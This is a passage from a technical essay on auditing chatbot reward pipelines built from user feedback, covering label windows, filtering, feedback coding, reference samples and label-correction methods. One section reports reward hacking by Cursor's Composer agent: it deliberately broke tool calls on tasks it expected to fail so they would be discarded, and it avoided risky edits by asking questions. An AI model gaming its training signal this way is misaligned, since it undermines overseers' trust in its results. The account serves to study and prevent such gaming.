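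Ten minutes can also be too short. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, users took an average of 1,580 seconds (26 minutes) to reply to ChatGPT and 931 seconds (16 minutes) to reply to Grok. A few very long gaps raise these averages, so most users may still have replied within ten minutes. If nine people reply after one minute and a tenth person replies after four hours, the average is about 25 minutes, even though nine of the ten replied within the limit.

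The more serious problem is that the gap before the user's next message depends on the reply. In *ShareChat*, the average gap rose with the length of the reply, levelling off beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 characters. Length explained very little of the difference between individual cases, but even a modest difference in averages can change a ranking.

| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
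| Users who eventually write again | 40% | 44% |
| Share of those who do so within ten minutes | 90% | 75% |
| Recorded continuations | 36% | 33% |

The speed of a reply can also affect whether the user continues the chat. *Worth the Wait?* examined everyday use of one chatbot, where 39.2% of replies led to another message. A one-unit increase on the study's scale of slowness lowered that chance by 1.3 percentage points, or by 1.8 points when congestion caused the delay. Users who did continue took about 19% longer to write their next message, so more of them would miss a fixed time limit. The effect of congestion was not clear for first replies, for models of GPT-4's class or for users in the United States. Still, a reward for continued chats could favour a quick answer over a better, slower one. Whether this is an error depends on the target value, which may reasonably include waiting time.

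No single time limit suits every product. A short limit misses late reactions, and a long one picks up messages unrelated to the reply. To choose, an auditor can take events from a month ago and plot how many arrived within one minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day of the reply, with a separate curve for each type of reply. If the curves differ at the chosen limit, that limit favours one type.

A company that trains frequently may also build its training data before all the windows have closed. If a batch ends at noon and the limit is ten minutes, the script should mark unanswered replies from 11:55 as pending. Labelling them as failures would penalise the newest version's replies regardless of their quality. The problem will get worse as AI agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor say that their coding agent Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but they expect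 future users to return only every few hours or less often.

### What Composer learned from discarded cases

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on its customers' reactions. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and a training step uses them to adjust the model. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to the model being trained. Training on an older version's behaviour makes it easier to reinforce a habit too strongly.

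In live tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't say whether the persistence figure is a share of requests or of edits. If it is a share of edits, an agent could raise it by avoiding difficult ones. The shorter delay may also have prevented some complaints, so the other two figures don't necessarily show that the code got better.

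Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The rule had looked like sensible cleaning because an invalid call seems to reveal little about the quality of the agent's code.

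The incentive is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns on average

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4$$

A discarded case contributes nothing to training, so it effectively earns 0. Broken calls still become more likely without being rewarded, because training makes honest attempts at this kind of task less likely, which makes other behaviour more likely. On tasks with an 80% success rate, an attempt earns +0.6 on average, so the agent keeps trying.

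With the earlier drift penalty and $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a broken call by $e^4$, or about 55. An agent that started by breaking 1% of its calls on these tasks would end up breaking 36%. The effect can be stronger because many training methods subtract the average reward from each case before updating the model. If the average is 0.2, a discarded case counts the same as an average one, and an honest attempt does better than a discarded case only when its chance of success is above 60%.

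Discarding these cases also makes the remaining data look better. Suppose the agent gets 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and can solve 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. If it tries them all, it solves 60. If it breaks its tool calls on every hard task, it solves only 48, but the hard tasks are discarded, so the success rate in the remaining data rises from 60% to 80%.

Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken tool calls and counting them as negative examples. In the calculation above, a broken call would then receive −1, which is worse than the −0.4 for an honest attempt.

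Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, but does not say how.

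With the same invented rewards, a question that always earns 0 has a higher expected reward than an edit whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50%, even if the request is clear. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, asking would have the higher expected reward only when that chance was below 40%. A fixed penalty is still crude because it ignores whether the question helped. A better reward would also give the question credit for the edit that follows the user's answer.

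One pipeline can penalise a kind of reply that another favours. Meta's thumbs-up model undervalued clarifying questions, while a missing penalty at Cursor made them too attractive.

A reward of 0 can also be deliberate, as it is when Cursor's Tab feature shows no suggestion. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, because $0.79\times1.28=1.01$, while the number of unaccepted ones fell considerably. The Tab team chose the point at which the model should do nothing, whereas Composer's discarding rule set that point by accident.

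Jackson and colleagues treat each case of reward hacking as a bug report, and argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with because they complain when they don't get what they want. But complaints help only if they reach the training data or the people monitoring the agent, and when the software discarded a broken tool call, it also discarded the customer's reaction.

### Filtering and resampling

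Before training their main reward model, Nie and colleagues filter pairs of replies by how much they differ in length and number of emojis, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on those features. But such a filter may also remove comparisons where the longer reply was better because it was longer.

However, filtering the reward model's data may not prevent a habit. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The assistant was copying the style of the earlier conversation, which the filter had left unchanged, so the team now cleans the training prompts too.

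Resampling looks more drastic than filtering but is often harmless. Han and colleagues raised hearts from about 0.1% of messages to 10% of their training data. Let $q$ be the chance that a reply gets a heart in the original log and $q'$ its chance in the resampled data. If the company keeps a share $s_1$ of replies with hearts and $s_0$ of replies without, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{s_1}{s_0}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

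Raising the share of replies with hearts from 0.1% to 10% requires $s_1/s_0$ to be about 111. For example, a company that keeps every reply with a heart would keep about 0.9% of the others. This sampling multiplies every reply's odds of a heart by the same number, so the order of the replies does not change. The accuracy measure that Han and colleagues used, which compares messages with and without hearts, doesn't depend on the proportions in the data either.

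Resampling does change the size of the scores. A reply with a 0.1% chance of a heart now scores 10%, and one with a 0.2% chance scores 18%, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 percentage points to 8.2. Choosing the best of four candidates still gives the same result. But if the company uses the probability itself as the reward and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, the larger gap makes the drift penalty much weaker relative to the reward. Using the logarithm of the odds avoids this problem because resampling adds 4.7 to every score, which leaves the gaps between scores unchanged.

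A company that resampled the data behind a reward score would also have to reset any threshold based on that score. Nie and colleagues, for instance, add the best of several candidate replies to their training set only if its reward passes a fixed minimum. After resampling, the scores can no longer be read as literal predictions. Han and colleagues' original assistant had an average heart score of 2.2% on a fixed set of prompts, far above the real rate of 0.1%.

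Resampling becomes harmful when the sampling rate depends on something about the reply other than its label. Suppose long replies get hearts 0.2% of the time and short ones 0.1%. If the company resamples each group separately so that 10% of its replies have hearts, the difference between long and short replies disappears. Resampling separately by topic would be much safer, because two replies to the same prompt share a topic. Even then, a small reward model may fit the resampled data differently, so the auditor should compare its rankings before and after resampling.

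### Reading labels from the next message

Some users say what they think of a response in their next message, such as "no, I asked for the 2024 figures". Companies can have a language model turn these messages into labels. Survey organisations face the same task with open questions, which people answer in their own words. The organisations write a list of categories, train coders to apply it, and have two coders independently label some of the same answers to see how often they agree.

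Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, coded every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. They used one category for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. Two of them coded about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback, and 0.60 for the detailed categories. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

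The language model GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Of the messages it marked as feedback, 61% were feedback according to the human codes, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. It assigned the right detailed category 49% of the time. Newer models probably classify messages more accurately, but an auditor has to test this on the company's own data.

Correctly coded praise can also be a poor training label. Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests.

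They therefore focused on negative feedback and tested whether the content of a complaint was useful for training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to prompts that had drawn complaints, once from the original request alone and once with the first reply and the complaint included. The researchers then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

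| Conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest this may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and training on complaints teaches a model to look for unstated wishes instead of following the instructions. Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score, but it raised Mistral's MT-Bench score.

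Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to help much, and blame the automated judges for it. In one experiment they planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by removing the condition from a command that deletes inactive accounts, so that it deletes every account. In another they used 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. A larger and a smaller model tried to improve each faulty reply, with and without the feedback. A strong language model, told what the user had objected to, then checked whether each new version fixed the problem.

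The same strong model also compared the two versions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the version written with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not. A tie verdict counts as a mistake.

| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
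| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback clearly helped with the planted errors, where human checks of the fixes agreed well with the automated ones (kappa 0.81). On the real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so some replies counted as fixed may not have been. The 34% and 54% therefore combine mistakes by the judge with mistakes about which reply was better.

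The two teams also tested different things, so both results can be true. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and showed that a complaint helps a model repair the reply that caused it. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on such repairs answers new questions better.

Biased judging explains one part of the earlier study well. When Liu and colleagues' reward model was given only the original request, it scored the reply written with access to the complaint above the one written without it 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. Biased judging explains the WildBench results less well, because the trained models were answering new questions and there was no complaint hidden from the judge.

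Another possible reason for the disappointing training results is that Liu and colleagues' models learned individual users' wishes as general rules. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is giving useful feedback, but the next person who asks may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether each real complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% passed. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter.

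Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested how much is lost when a complaint is recorded only as negative. On a smaller set of planted errors, the smaller model fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. A company that codes a detailed correction as −1 therefore discards much of what the user said.

### A small model that learned from polite customers

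Coding errors can build up when a model keeps learning from its own work. Kongsilp tested this with simulations in *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026). A 0.6-billion-parameter model did 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts accepted as successful. When acceptance depended on the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

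In other runs, a second model judged the agent's success from the simulated customer's reaction. One version of this model often mistook polite thanks after a failure for approval, such as when a customer thanked the agent for trying and left without buying anything. Three of its five runs each learned from one to three such failures and collapsed to a score of 0 to 3 after the first night. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

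Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the message contains a clear verdict on the result. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five runs trained on its labels scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after the reader misread one failure on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although only 2% to 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but accurate labels may not be enough when there are few of them.

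A low error rate can still produce mostly wrong labels if failures are common. In a hypothetical case, a model succeeds at 15 of 100 tasks. Few customers give a clear verdict, so the reader accepts only 10% of the successes. It also accepts 3% of the failures. On average, it accepts 1.5 successes and 2.55 failures, so 63% of the accepted attempts are failures. The auditor should therefore check what share of accepted attempts really succeeded, as well as how often the reader misreads a message.

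Kongsilp also used a customer service simulation in which customers could not see whether the agent had changed the booking correctly. The reader accepted 232 conversations from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the task had succeeded in only 47 of them. The customers' thanks were sincere and the reader had interpreted them correctly, so better coding can't remove this measurement error. The model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so wrong labels may explain only part of the decline.

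The models were very small, and all the customers were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shop's customers, and the instructions for building the improved reader included an example very similar to the messages the previous one had misread. The experiments are good evidence that a few wrong labels can ruin a small model that learns unattended, but they don't show how often this would happen with real users.

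### Five checks on the pipeline

If the company has kept the raw events, the auditor can rebuild the labels from them with a second script, written by someone who has not seen the first. The auditor should count disagreements by reply type, because two scripts that disagree on only 0.5% of all labels may disagree on 5% of replies that contain a tool call. Rebuilding the same month's labels with windows of five minutes, ten minutes and an hour shows whether the choice of window changes which version of the assistant ranks higher.

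Testers can plant events to check whether the pipeline labels difficult cases correctly. A tester can click on an earlier reply, withdraw a thumbs-up, answer after eleven minutes, go offline before clicking or trigger a broken tool call, and then look up the resulting label. The company should tag these events so it can remove them before training. One event per rule is usually enough to find a mistake that happens every time. Finding occasional faults takes more events. If 300 planted events all get the right label, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

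When a language model labels messages, people should code a random sample without seeing the model's labels, and two people should code part of that sample independently. A second language model is a weaker check because it may make the same mistakes. Kongsilp had a 32-billion-parameter model write several kinds of reactions and then classify them. It classified half of its own polite complaints as approval.

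Error rates also vary with the subject. When Kongsilp tested an earlier model on kinds of task left out of its training, it labelled between 0.5% and 8.1% of rejections as approval, with the highest rate for booking and ordering. The auditor should also compare error rates between types of reply. Suppose people find 100 complaints after frank replies and 100 after agreeable ones, and the model labels 4 of the first group and 16 of the second as approval. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the labels favour agreeable replies.

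The auditor should count dropped cases by reason, reply type and assistant version. If invalid tool calls make up 1% of cases one week and 6% the next, someone should read a sample before the next training run. The auditor can also recalculate the results, counting every dropped case as a failure. In the earlier example with 40 hard tasks, this would lower the success rate from 80% to 48% and expose the problem. Dropped test cases should be handled the same way. Kongsilp left out test conversations that broke, for instance by running past the length limit, and notes that counting them as failures would have lowered the collapsed models' scores further.

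Finally, the auditor should check that live experiments still contain the groups the company assigned. Suppose a company splits a million users equally between two versions, but the analysis contains 502,000 users of one and 498,000 of the other. Chance would produce a difference at least this large in only about one in 16,000 experiments. Perhaps one version crashes on older phones before the app records anything, or a filter for automated accounts removes more people from one group. Counting users before and after each step shows where the difference arises. The company can also give both groups the same version. Any difference in labels beyond chance must then come from the assignment or the pipeline.

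Even when the groups are equal, one version may respond faster. GitHub also tracks response time in its live tests, which at least reveals such a difference. To find out how much the difference matters, a company can slow the faster version for a random share of its users. If that version's lead in continued chats then disappears, the lead came from its speed.

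## Measure and correct the errors with a reference sample

The checks so far give results in different units, such as a ratio of response rates or a share of mislabelled messages, so the auditor can't use them to tell which error matters most. To put all the errors on one scale, the auditor draws a random reference sample of replies, has people judge them carefully against the target value, and expresses each error as a change in the share of good replies.

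### How to draw the sample

In the example of the invented assistant whose users describe flawed plans, users click on 1% of logged replies, and the log covers 60% of intended use. A random sample of 2,000 logged replies would contain only about 20 with a click, too few to compare clicks with judgements. The auditor therefore samples three groups separately.

| Group | Share of intended use | Agreeable replies judged | Frank replies judged |
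|---|---|---|---|
| Logged, with a click | 0.6% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Logged, without a click | 59.4% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Outside the log, from a consenting panel | 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

At ten minutes per reply, 12,000 judgements take 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

Clicked replies are heavily oversampled, so clicked and unclicked replies each need a weight that restores their real share. Suppose 66% of clicked agreeable replies are good, compared with 62% of unclicked ones, while 56% of clicked frank replies are good, compared with 67% of unclicked ones. With the right weights, frank replies lead by 5 percentage points across the log. Pooling the two logged groups without weights would put agreeable replies ahead by 2.5 points.

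Judges should see the whole conversation and any facts they need, but not the clicks. Someone else should sort the replies into agreeable and frank ones, so a judge's opinion of the style doesn't influence the sorting. Taking only one reply per user keeps the judgements close to independent.

The two kinds of reply also have to answer similar prompts. If the assistant mostly agrees with sensible plans, its agreeable replies will look good because the plans were good. The auditor can match the prompts by topic and quality of plan, or have the assistant write the other kind of reply to the same prompt and have both replies judged. Users never saw that second reply, so it helps to measure quality, but there is no click on it to check.

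Half of the judged replies should stay out of any correction, because the auditor will need them to test whether the correction works.

### An error budget for agreeable replies

In this invented budget, the gap is the score of agreeable replies minus the score of frank ones. The last column shows how many replies would be agreeable after training on each pair of scores, starting from an even split and with $\beta=0.1$.

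| Source of the scores | Agreeable | Frank | Gap | Error removed at this step | Agreeable after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | | 95% |
| Correctly processed clicks | 0.77 | 0.52 | +0.25 | Processing, 0.05 | 92% |
| Careful judgement of the clicked replies | 0.66 | 0.56 | +0.10 | Measurement, 0.15 | 73% |
| Careful judgement of all logged replies | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.05 | Nonresponse, 0.15 | 38% |
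| Careful judgement of all intended use | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | Coverage, 0.05 | 27% |

The first row comes directly from the training file, and the second from labels rebuilt from the raw events. The third uses judges' verdicts instead of users' verdicts on the same clicked replies. The fourth adds replies without clicks, and the fifth adds the panel, where frank replies lead by 17.5 points.

The four errors add up to 0.40, the difference between +0.30 and −0.10. If their contributions are additive, removing any one error still leaves agreeable replies at least 0.15 ahead, and removing the two largest produces a tie. A team that repaired only its processing script would still end up with an assistant that agrees 92% of the time. Errors can also offset each other, in which case repairing one makes the trained model worse.

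With $n$ judged replies of each kind, the standard error of a gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of good replies. For $n=2{,}000$ this is at most about 0.016, which gives a 95% margin of error of 0.03. The gap of −0.05 across the log is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The nonresponse error compares two separate samples, so its margin is wider, at 0.15 plus or minus 0.04. The coverage error is 0.05 plus or minus 0.02, because only the 40% of use outside the log contributes to it. The processing error has no sampling error at all if the auditor rebuilds every label.

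The order of the steps changes how the total is split between nonresponse and measurement, but not the total itself. Suppose the auditor had first persuaded all the silent users to click and found a gap of +0.15. Nonresponse would then account for 0.10 and measurement for 0.20. Both splits are correct. They differ because users who click unprompted are misled less often here than those who have to be asked. The order in the table is easier to carry out because it needs judges but no answers from silent users. Budgets from different months are comparable only if the auditor uses the same order each time.

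### Reweighting

The oldest correction is inverse probability weighting. The reference sample shows how often users click on good and bad replies of each kind, which had to be assumed in the Cisco model.

Reweighting the correctly processed clicks in the budget reduces the gap from +0.25 to about +0.10. Agreeable replies still lead because the method corrects for who responded but can't correct their mistaken ratings, since it has to treat every thumbs-up as a good reply and every thumbs-down as a bad one. It also can't help with groups that never appear in the log, because it has no clicks from them to reweight.

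Large weights cost precision. If 100 clicks have a weight of 50 and 900 have a weight of 5, the thousand clicks contain about as much information as 331 equally weighted ones. (The formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.)

Reweighting can also adjust for a change of assistant. Xia and colleagues consider the case where one model wrote the judged pairs of replies and another supplied most of the data. They weight each pair by how much likelier the second model is than the first to write those two replies. If it is twice as likely to write each of them, the pair counts four times. This works only if the first model had a reasonable chance of writing every relevant reply, so last year's reference sample doesn't help with a style that the assistant has only just picked up.

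### CleanRM's correction for wrong labels

CleanRM, published in October 2026, corrects the labels themselves. Pan and colleagues start with a large set of noisy labels and a small set of clean ones, and train a network to estimate the flip rates $\mu$ (good replies labelled bad) and $\nu$ (bad replies labelled good) separately for each reply. A recorded label $\ell$ of 1 or 0 then becomes

$$\frac{\ell-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

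For example, if $\mu=0.2$ and $\nu=0.1$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to the correct label. Good replies get a 1 in 80% of cases, so their corrected labels average $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14$, which is 1. For bad replies the average is 0.

The software estimates the flip rates by adjusting them until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones. It measures the resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one set of points onto another. Two points count as farther apart if their labels differ or their replies have different content, so the method tends to compare a noisy label on a tax answer with clean labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains on a loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) that applies the same correction.

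Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are right and $\mu+\nu$ is below 1 for every reply. Their proof that the rates can be recovered also assumes that similar replies include both good and bad ones. If the reference sample contains no bad agreeable replies, the software cannot learn how often users approve of them.

They tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training data clean and simulated noise in the rest by flipping labels at rates based on another model's predictions. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 when a model does worse than always guessing the average.

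| Dataset | Noisy labels, uncorrected | One flip rate for all replies | Best rival without clean labels | Best rival with clean labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Allowing the rates to vary between replies produced most of the improvement, as expected if errors that depend on the reply are the most harmful. The clean labels helped less. CleanRM beat the best method without them by between 0.02 and 0.06, and some other methods had smaller average absolute errors. When the researchers used the reward models to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests, an AI judge rated 79% of its replies to one set of attacks as safe, compared with 67% after training on uncorrected labels.

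HelpSteer has about 37,000 replies, so 5% is fewer than 2,000 clean labels, which a company could afford. But hearts are much harder to correct than the labels in these simulations. Suppose good replies get a heart 0.5% of the time and bad ones 0.1%. Then $1-\mu-\nu$ is only 0.004, and the correction turns each heart into a label of about 250. If 70% of replies are good and the software estimates $\nu$ as 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the corrected share of good replies falls to 60%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the flip rate would thus be as large as the difference between agreeable and frank replies.

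Oversampling clicked replies reduces the number of judgments needed. Measuring a heart rate of 0.1% on bad replies to within half its value would require about 15,000 judged bad replies. Judges can instead check 500 replies that got a heart, of which about 8% would be bad in this example, plus or minus 2.4 points. Combining that result with the overall heart rate and the overall share of bad replies gives $\nu$ to within about 30%, plus any error in the overall share of bad replies.

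### Combining many biased labels with a few good ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the judged replies to measure how wrong a cheap prediction is, then subtracts that error everywhere. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace it to the difference estimator that survey researchers have long used. If $f$ is the prediction for a reply and $v$ the judges' verdict, the estimated share of good replies is

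$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-f_i)$$

where $N$ is the size of the log and $n$ the number of judged replies. Suppose a model predicts from clicks and text that 75% of a million agreeable replies are good. On 2,000 judged replies it predicts 74%, but the judges find 61%. The model is 13 points too generous, so the estimate is 62%.

Even a badly biased prediction leaves the corrected estimate unbiased, as long as the judged replies represent the same population as the log. The prediction improves precision only if it helps to tell good replies from bad ones. With a well-calibrated prediction that explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in verdicts, $n$ judged replies give about as much precision as $n/(1-R^2)$ would without it. An $R^2$ of 0.1 increases the effective sample size by 11%, and an $R^2$ of 0.4 increases it by 67%.

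Gains with real data have been modest. Wei and Zhu combined two large American surveys with millions of census records and predicted 83 outcomes, such as opinions and health conditions. For averages, models trained on earlier survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and the best language models increased it by less than 3%. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, which measure how an outcome differs between groups. This matters to auditors, who need the difference between agreeable and frank replies more than the average. Wei and Zhu also warn that the method doesn't correct nonresponse or coverage bias in the judged sample, and that the correction can be unstable when that sample is very small.

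*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that when the predictions come from an AI judge no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of clean labels needed by more than half. It also cites a result that a popular version of prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the clean labels alone. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) offers a variant designed to prevent this and to choose which cases people should label next. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of clean labels needed to detect an effect, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions contain no information.

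The same idea works during training. Xia and colleagues calculate the training loss on all the AI-generated labels. On the human-judged pairs they calculate it twice, once with the AI labels and once with the human labels, and subtract the difference from the total. They apply this to direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

One experiment randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a public dialogue dataset, then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. The assistant trained on this mixture beat reference replies 55.3% of the time without the correction and 67.1% with it, close to the 68.0% achieved with only true labels. Random flips are the easier case. In a second experiment, a weak AI model chose the labels, and it agreed with a stronger model, which stood in for people, on only 62% of pairs. The correction raised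 the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the stronger model chose all the labels. A company whose log has single replies rather than pairs would first have to adapt the method.

Frankel and colleagues argue that insisting on zero bias is a mistake when clean labels are scarce. Their method mixes the two sources and accepts some bias in return for less random error. For a single number, the best weight on the clean estimate is roughly

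$$\frac{B^2}{B^2+s^2}$$

where $B$ is the bias of the cheap labels and $s$ the standard error of the clean estimate. With 50 judged replies of each kind, $s$ is about 0.1. In the invented budget, the bias of 0.40 would put 94% of the weight on the judges and give a gap of −0.08. If the bias were only 0.05, the judges would get 20%.

They trained a reward model on public preference data, using true labels for 1% of the pairs and randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the rest. The model picked the better reply 77% of the time, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for training on the true labels alone. They also ran tests with true labels for 5% of the pairs and real AI models as labellers, whose mistakes clustered on features such as length and formatting.

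| Labeller's agreement with people | True labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

When the labeller is poor enough, pooling all the labels works worse than ignoring the cheap ones. ABC-Align's advantage is harder to interpret. In the last row, an untrained model supplied the labels and agreed with people only as often as random guessing would, yet accuracy rose by five points. Uninformative labels can't have taught the reward model anything about quality, so some of that gain must have another cause, such as chance or a steadying effect on training.

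Accepting some bias is also risky when the logs are used to train an assistant. The formula treats all bias alike, but training responds to the part that varies with the assistant's behaviour. A remaining bias of 0.05 towards agreeable replies may be acceptable in an estimate, but it will still push the assistant towards agreement. The company also has to estimate $B$ from the same few clean labels, and with a standard error of 0.1 it can't reliably tell a bias of 0.05 from one of 0.20.

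### When the judges are wrong or disagree

All these methods treat the judges' verdicts as the truth, but judges make mistakes and have values of their own. If the specialists who judge an advice assistant like bluntness, the correction will make the assistant blunt, and this change will be counted as the removal of an error.

The evidence for this objection is strongest in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used shared criteria to rate 360 AI-written replies on eight factors. They disagreed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on five-point scales, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist had a coherent view of good care, including how directive a reply should be. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists agreement figures for what appears to be the same study. The intraclass correlations, which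 approach 1 when raters agree, were between 0.09 and 0.30, and another measure of agreement was lower than expected by chance.

Annotators can agree much more closely on narrower questions. *Measurement Without Validity* also describes an audit of test tasks for web-browsing agents, in which pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on questions such as whether a task was ambiguous. Annotators are likely to judge "the reply contains no material tax error" more consistently than "the reply is good for the user".

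Replacing experts with ordinary users doesn't remove the problem. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, under three sets of instructions. Compared with its default replies, the model endorsed the writer's view of events more often when told to act as a close friend and less often when told to act as a therapist. Lay raters found the three versions similarly helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and correctly recognised 86% of the replies that contained none.

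If we treat the trained raters as correct, the flip-rate formula gives $1-0.40-0.14=0.46$, so a 20-point difference in endorsement between two assistants would appear as about 9 points in lay judges' ratings. Two AI judges agreed substantially with the trained raters, so prediction-powered inference could combine many cheap labels from AI judges with a small set from trained people.

The company can reduce its dependence on any one judge by using several and calculating the gap separately for each. A judge who is stricter about every reply still finds the same gap, because the strictness lowers the scores of frank and agreeable replies equally. Disagreement about how directive a reply should be does change the gap, because it affects the two kinds of reply differently. If three judges find gaps of −0.16, −0.10 and −0.04, they disagree about the size but all prefer frank replies. If one of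 them instead finds +0.10, that judge prefers agreeable replies, and the ranking depends on which judge the company uses.

Averaging the verdicts would hide this. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts is part of what an evaluation should study, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. Some disagreement is just inconsistency, like that of the paid raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied. Giving judges some replies twice separates inconsistency from disagreement over values, because inconsistent judges will contradict their own earlier verdicts.

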